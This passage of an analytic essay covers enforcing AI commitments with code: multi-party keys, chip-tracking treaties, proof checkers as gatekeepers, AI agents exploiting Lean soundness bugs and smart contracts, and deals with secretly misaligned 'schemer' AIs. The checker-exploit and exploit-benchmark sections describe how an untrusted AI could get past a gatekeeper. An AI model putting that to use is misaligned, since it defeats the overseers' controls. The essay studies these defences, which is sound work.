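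In this case the government stopped a company from offering models but didn't force it to break a safety promise, so the case is only indirect evidence that the government could. However, it would need to reach largely the same people to do either. If six of seven shares unlock a model and two of the holders live in the United States, an order to those two is enough to keep it locked. Unlocking it takes four more holders, and those in other countries could refuse. A company that fears a forced release more than a forced shutdown should therefore require many shares and spread them across countries.

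The same approach works for firmware. If one American manufacturer signs it, the US government can change the rules by ordering that manufacturer to sign different ones. If the US and Chinese governments must both sign, neither can change the rules alone. Either could still make or buy chips without the device, but Aarne and Petrie point out that this takes time and gives others a chance to react.

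Deposits are the easiest of the three devices for a government to defeat, because it can ignore them. If it ordered a company to release a model for military use, the company would lose its deposit and the government would still get the model. The contract's designers would have to decide whether to excuse a company acting under orders, and such an exception would give the government an emergency power.

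### Four differences from blockchains

AI companies would face fewer and more powerful overseers than the users of a large blockchain do. Ethereum has thousands of validators, while the firmware scheme might have three approvers. If each approver independently had a 5% chance of agreeing to abandon a rule in a given year, the chance of all three agreeing that year would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But governments respond to the same events, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. If all three came to believe that AI would decide the next war, or that the cap was badly damaging their economies, the chance could rise towards 1 in 20.

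The gains from breaking a rule are also larger in AI than on a blockchain. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 took about $6.3 billion in a single theft, whereas Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in three months, and a government might expect advanced AI to bring it lasting military superiority. A blockchain's operators usually have to weigh a theft against the value of a currency they own. It is much harder to name anything a government would lose by breaking an AI rule that is worth as much as military superiority.

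People who steal a model also don't need anyone's cooperation to use it, because the weights run on any suitable computer. Stolen ether has value only while validators process payments with it and other people accept it. Validators who agree can therefore undo a theft on a blockchain, even weeks later, as happened on Gnosis Chain. No vote can recall a copied model, so a device that protects weights has to work every time.

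Finally, people who object to a changed AI rule can't move to a separate system that keeps the old one. Ethereum Classic's founders kept their old ledger, and Hive's users moved to a chain that Justin Sun didn't control. If three governments raise the limit on AI training, people who preferred the old limit will still live with the models trained under the new one. Engineers can resign and customers can choose another company, but neither choice preserves the old rule. One of the main restraints on a blockchain's operators, the risk that users will leave and keep the old rules, is therefore absent.

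All four differences make it harder to bind an AI company or its overseers with code. But AI companies, unlike blockchain thieves, depend on a very large number of specialised chips, which nobody can copy.

### Tracking the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that uses this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and would track new ones from the factory.

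A company that cheated by training on 16 unmonitored H100 chips could reach 10²² operations in two weeks, but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves half of that in training. The table shows how many hidden chips would finish a run in 100 days.

| Size of secret training run | Chips needed | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
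| 10²⁴ operations | About 230 | $7 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 23,000 | $720 million |

The larger project would need around 16 megawatts for the chips alone, so electricity records might expose it. A company could hide 230 chips much more easily. Hiding them would be less dangerous as long as a training run of that size can't produce a powerful model, but better training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make interviews and whistleblowers useful.

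Tracking also affects whether a country would want to cheat. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two countries that can keep an agreement or defect. In a simplified version of their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a country that defects first wins with probability w, and an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability c, defection pays when

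(1 − c) × w × W > 1

If a government values victory 1.5 times as much as the present balance and has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, defection stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 11%. That is close to the 10% Aarne and Petrie give for their fuller model. The threshold depends heavily on how much the government values victory. If it valued victory three times as much as the present balance, it would defect unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 56%.

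Chip tracking mainly reduces w, because the other country finds out about a defection sooner and can restart its own programme before falling far behind. When W is 1.5, defection doesn't pay if w is below two thirds, even for a government that sees no danger of catastrophe. When W is 3, w would have to fall below one third, which early warning alone is unlikely to achieve.

For the same reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies behaviour would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. If chips only report what they do, a country that catches another cheating can respond immediately. If chips block forbidden work, a country that has secretly learned to disable the restriction gains a lead while its rival is still trying to do the same. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage,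 but did not find that plausible in 2025.

Even if chips enforced a treaty's rules, someone would still have to track the chips, because a government could claim that a shipment had got lost and then use it in secret. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might need a licence that expires, so that approvers could refuse to renew it for missing chips.

Under such a treaty, an AI company would have far less reason to break its own promises. Its rivals would face the same limits, which removes the objection that led Anthropic to give up its commitment to pause. The company also couldn't buy enough untracked chips for a large training run without the help of many suppliers. But the two leading governments could still change the limits together, since Scher and colleagues keep the governing council small so that it can adapt quickly. Monitoring also can't stop a government that cheats openly, so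 the draft treaty relies on sanctions and, if they fail, on other countries disrupting the project.

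## Whether code could bind an AI system, or bind people towards one

Treaties and chip rules restrain the people who build AI systems. Code might also restrain the systems themselves, or let them make and receive credible promises. Researchers have measured how well AI finds flaws in the kinds of software that would restrain it, and mathematicians have proved what programs can achieve when they read each other's code. But nearly all the work on promises to AI systems is still at the proposal stage.

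### Mistakes in the checker

An AI restrained by a provable contract can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, but it could look for a mistake in the checker, and one mistake may be enough. If a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1, it will accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A cap on training and a ban on making dangerous germs would then both fail.

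Tristan Stérin's search had found no such mistake in Lean's official checker, but on 22 July 2026 the Lean (2026) release notes described one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The mistake was not very dangerous, because an attacker could use it only from inside the process that ran the checker, where there were cruder ways to cheat.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was invalid, but Lean's official checker accepted it.

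A week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, also accepted the proof. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the two programs had unrelated mistakes and the proof exploited both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's mistake. Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem in Lean on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

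Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expected AIs to find more such bugs. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he wrote in a comment reproduced by Openwall (2026). The Lean release of 10 August fixed several further mistakes. The release of 14 September fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models.

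The September mistakes affect only proofs deliberately constructed to exploit them. They pose little risk to mathematicians checking their own work, but a much greater risk to a gatekeeper for an untrusted AI, because the AI writing the proofs may be trying to get past it.

### How much a second checker helps

A gatekeeper could require several checkers to accept each proof. Suppose that, at any given time, each checker has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that an AI knows about and the developers don't. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that every checker has one is 1% with two checkers and 0.1% with three. The AI would also have to exploit all the mistakes in a single proof, as Kumar's did.

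The checkers' mistakes are only partly independent, though. A third Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same Collatz mistake as the official checker because its developers had copied that part of the design. Nanoda accepted one of the false proofs from September, but it caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from a different mistake.

Updating proof checkers promptly also helps. The developers of nanoda had fixed its mistake before Kumar published the false disproof, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. The disproof stood for three days. This did no harm in mathematics, but an error that lasted that long in a laboratory could do harm. A gatekeeper could therefore hold back irreversible actions, such as making a new virus, for a week or two and then recheck the proof with the latest versions.

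Lean's developers have encouraged others to write more checkers. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares them, listed 36. Fifteen rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, although some of the 15 are versions of the same program. The tests consist of known tricks, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker would catch a new one. Requiring many checkers to agree also means that more valid proofs fail, because any one checker can wrongly reject them. If five checkers each wrongly rejected 1% of valid proofs, independently of each other, about 5% of valid proofs would fail.

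AI can also build the defences. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write new checkers and proofs that the checkers are correct. The new checkers exposed mistakes in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. A solver is a program that answers questions such as whether any route into a network exists. People can't confirm a "no" just by looking at it, so in this design a "no" counts only if a checker accepts the evidence for it.

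Tegmark and Omohundro would have let AI write everything except the proof checker. Philipp lets AI write the checker too, arguing that a proof about the checker replaces trust in whoever wrote it. But another program has to check that proof, so people still have to trust something, and the design includes a list of what that is.

### Flaws outside the proof

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes how a program proved safe can still do harm, even if the proof checker is perfect. The proof concerns a mathematical model of how a computer runs the program, and the real computer may behave differently.

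*Who Watches the Watchers* reports an experiment in which a Claude agent attacked a file-compression program whose developers had proved that unpacking a compressed file always restores the original. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the proven code. It did find flaws in parts the proofs did not cover.

A gatekeeper has such parts too, including the counter that adds up operations and the software that stores secret keys. The best measurements of how well AI attacks code that guards something valuable come from smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting known flaws in a test environment, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which had come out just over six months earlier.

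Those flaws came mostly from public auditing competitions, so the models may have read about them during training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided this by using 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best AI agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to carry out a theft succeeded. One of the three authors works for BlockSec, which sells security audits and so has an interest in showing that customers still need human auditors, but that interest does not explain away the failure of every attempt.

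A larger test in June, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used 541 thefts from 2020 to 2026 and had a different result.

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Identify the flaw | Score of 37.5% |
| Carry out the theft on a copy of the blockchain | 43.7% of the original thief's profit, on average |
| Repair the program without breaking it | Just under a quarter of 94 programs |

The agent that scored best at theft took $57.4 million in simulated money across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or under $500 in total. Huang and colleagues told the agents which function was faulty before asking them to exploit it, while Peng and colleagues gave no hints. This probably explains part of the difference. Some of the older thefts may also have been in the models' training data.

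These scores are from the first half of 2026, and companies have since released stronger models. The scores suggest that agents found it harder to repair a flaw than to exploit one. Only 153 of the 541 programs were designed to let their owners replace the code. The other 388 were the strongest commitments in the collection because nobody could alter them, but this also meant that nobody could fix their flaws.

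Smart contracts that penalize an AI company and software that confines an AI would both face attackers with these skills. The measurements don't show that a small gatekeeper will fail, because most smart contracts are more complicated than a gatekeeper and few come with proofs. But code that withstands human attackers this year may fail against next year's AI.

### When programs can read each other

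AI agents that do business with each other will also need ways to keep promises. Suppose Ana's and Ben's AI agents have agreed to exchange market research reports at noon. Preparing a report costs $2,000, and receiving the other side's is worth $5,000. The agents will never deal with each other again, and no court will hear a dispute. The table shows each side's result in thousands of dollars.

| | Ben's agent sends | Ben's agent sends nothing |
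|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent sends | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana −2, Ben 5 |
| Ana's agent sends nothing | Ana 5, Ben −2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Ana is $2,000 better off if her agent sends nothing, whatever Ben's agent does. The same is true for Ben, so both end up with nothing, although they could have had $3,000 each. Economists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Now suppose each side hands the decision to a short program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Ana submits a program that sends her report if Ben's program is identical to it and otherwise sends nothing. If Ben submits the same program, both reports go out. If he changes it to cheat, Ana's program sends nothing and he can get no more than zero. Neither can gain by switching to another program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004.

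Ana's program is fragile because one extra space in Ben's copy would ruin the deal. A more tolerant program sends the report if it can find a proof that the other program will send too. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 implies that two such programs will both send, rather than wait for each other forever.

1. Let A mean "Ana's program sends" and B mean "Ben's program sends". By design, A is true if a proof of B exists, and B is true if a proof of A exists.
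2. Suppose there were a proof of "A and B". It would contain a proof of each half, so both programs would send. This shows that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that when a logical system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of "A and B" therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both send.

This mathematical result assumes that the programs can search for long enough and that the checker has no errors. If Ana's checker had a flaw like the one in Lean, Ben could write a program that seemed guaranteed to send a report but never did.

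Current AI systems also do not fit the description well, because two neural networks could not prove much about each other by reading each other's parameters. They could instead put the promise in something simpler, such as a smart contract. If each side locked up more than $2,000 in the contract and lost it if it did not send its report, sending the report would be the better choice whatever the other side did. The contract would still need some way to tell a real report from a worthless file.

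### Readable promises and readable threats

Programs that read each other can also reach much less friendly results. Suppose Ben publishes his program first. It sends his report with a probability of only 45%, and only if Ana's program always sends hers. If Ana accepts, she gets on average

0.45 × 5 − 2 = 0.25

or $250, while Ben gets

5 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.1

or $4,100. If she refuses, she gets nothing. A general theorem covers such cases. With suitable programs, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves, and this includes very unequal outcomes.

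Suppose Ben also has a copy of Ana's customer list and demands $7,000 to keep it private. Publishing it would cost her $8,000 and cost him $1,000 in legal trouble. Ordinarily, Ana might refuse, because Ben would then have no reason to spend $1,000 on revenge. But if he has handed the decision to a program that will publish the list unless she pays, and she can read the program, she knows he will carry out the threat. The program makes his threat believable for the same reason it made the promise to exchange reports believable.

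Much depends on who commits first. Ana's best protection is to commit before Ben does, with a program that never pays blackmailers. If Ben reads it before committing himself, he can see that a threat would only cost him money. If both commit before reading the other's program, the list gets published and both lose.

The people who arrange transactions into blocks on a blockchain decide which transactions go first, and they can make money from this. Suppose Ana's agent publishes an order to buy 1,000 tokens at up to $10.50 each when the price is $10. Whoever assembles the next block can buy the 1,000 tokens on offer at $10, resell them to her agent at $10.50 and keep $500. Nobody has broken a rule, and her agent's commitment worked as she wrote it.

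Xinyuan Sun and colleagues, in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), use such trading to warn that devices meant to help AI agents cooperate may not withstand people who profit from manipulating them. They argue from examples and call for experiments, but don't measure how AI agents behave. The warning applies to Ana and Ben, because whoever orders their commitments could sell Ben the right to go first. One remedy is for both sides to submit encrypted programs, which the contract opens only after it has received both. Ben's threat would then be revealed too late to influence what Ana wrote.

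### Promises to an AI system

People may also want to make a deal with an AI. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny and colleagues consider an AI that secretly has different goals from its developers but cannot yet get what it wants by force. It might agree to work honestly, or to reveal what it knows about its own flaws, in return for something it values. They call the difficulty of making credible commitments a fundamental bottleneck, because the AI has little reason to believe that people will keep their side of the deal.

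A company that has received the AI's help no longer needs to pay for it, much as a government no longer needs to protect a patent once the invention exists. The AI cannot sue, and the staff who promised payment may have left by the time it is due. Anthropic has published research on planting false beliefs in models by training them on fabricated documents, so the AI may also know that developers deceive models in experiments.

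Suppose a company promises an AI a reward it values at 10 for help that would require it to give up something it values at 3. The AI should accept if it thinks the chance of payment is above 30%. If it puts the chance at 20%, the company could double the reward, but the company would then save twice as much by not paying, so the AI might lower its estimate. A larger reward therefore doesn't reliably make up for a lack of trust.

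Stastny and colleagues suggest mostly social remedies, such as legal precedents and a norm against lying to AI systems. Cleo Nardo has proposed relying on a list of trusted people to make promises to AIs credible. For example, a company might put a reward of $10 million in a wallet that any four of seven such people can open. The company could no longer take the money back by itself. But any four of them could spend it on something else or withhold it by refusing to sign. They would also have to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, so the AI would have to trust their judgement as well as their honesty.

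### Proving that a model still exists

Some promises require less judgement, such as Anthropic's promise in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently check whether it is keeping this promise, but existing cryptographic methods would make this possible.

1. When the company archives a model, it publishes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the file.
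2. An auditor confirms that the fingerprint belongs to the real model. Otherwise the company could archive a file full of zeros and look after it faithfully.
3. At regular intervals, a public source of random numbers picks pieces of the file.
4. The company publishes a short proof that it still has those pieces. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about their contents.

The company does not need to read out the whole file. If it has lost 1% of the pieces, it will pass a check of 460 random ones with a probability of

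0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%

Passing twelve months in a row by luck would be practically impossible. Anyone who stores the file with some spare data can rebuild it after a small loss, so the checks only need to catch larger losses.

The mathematics is well established, but its use for AI models is still a proposal. That use would detect a broken promise but not prevent one. The table compares how many people would have to agree to break each promise.

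| Arrangement | Who could break the promise | Would outsiders find out? |
|---|---|---|
| The company promises to keep the weights | The company alone | Probably not |
| It also publishes regular storage proofs | The company alone | Yes, when a proof fails to appear |
| It registers a worthless file at the start | The company and its auditor | Only if somebody talks |
| Five independent archives also keep copies | The company and all five archives | Yes, if the archives publish proofs too |
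| Seven trusted people control a payment | Any four of them | Yes, if the money is on a public blockchain |

By this count, Nardo's list is harder to override than storage proofs without extra copies, because one company can delete its own file. But the company has much less reason to break its storage promise. Keeping a large model costs a few hundred dollars per year, or perhaps $10,000 over thirty years with backups, while the seven people would control $10 million. The storage promise would be seriously tested only if keeping the file became a burden, for instance because a court case depended on it or the company went bankrupt.

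Archives would make deletion much harder, but each copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Encrypting the copies and dividing the key would reduce that risk, but enough key holders could then break the promise by refusing to cooperate. If an AI wants somebody to run it again one day, proof that its stored file exists doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

A developer could also promise to relax an AI's restrictions, such as limits on network access, once the AI has passed certain tests. The developer might publish a program that lists the tests and alerts the public if the AI passes them but the restrictions stay in place. The developer could again break the promise alone, but the public would know.

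All these arrangements also depend on the AI believing what it reads about them, and its developer controls most of what it reads. A company could show it a forged ledger recording a payment that never happened. Bitcoin's ledger would be unusually expensive to forge, because the forger would have to pay for the proof of work. By Budish's figures, that costs about $36 million for a day's blocks. But the AI would have to check that work itself or trust the tools its developer gave it.
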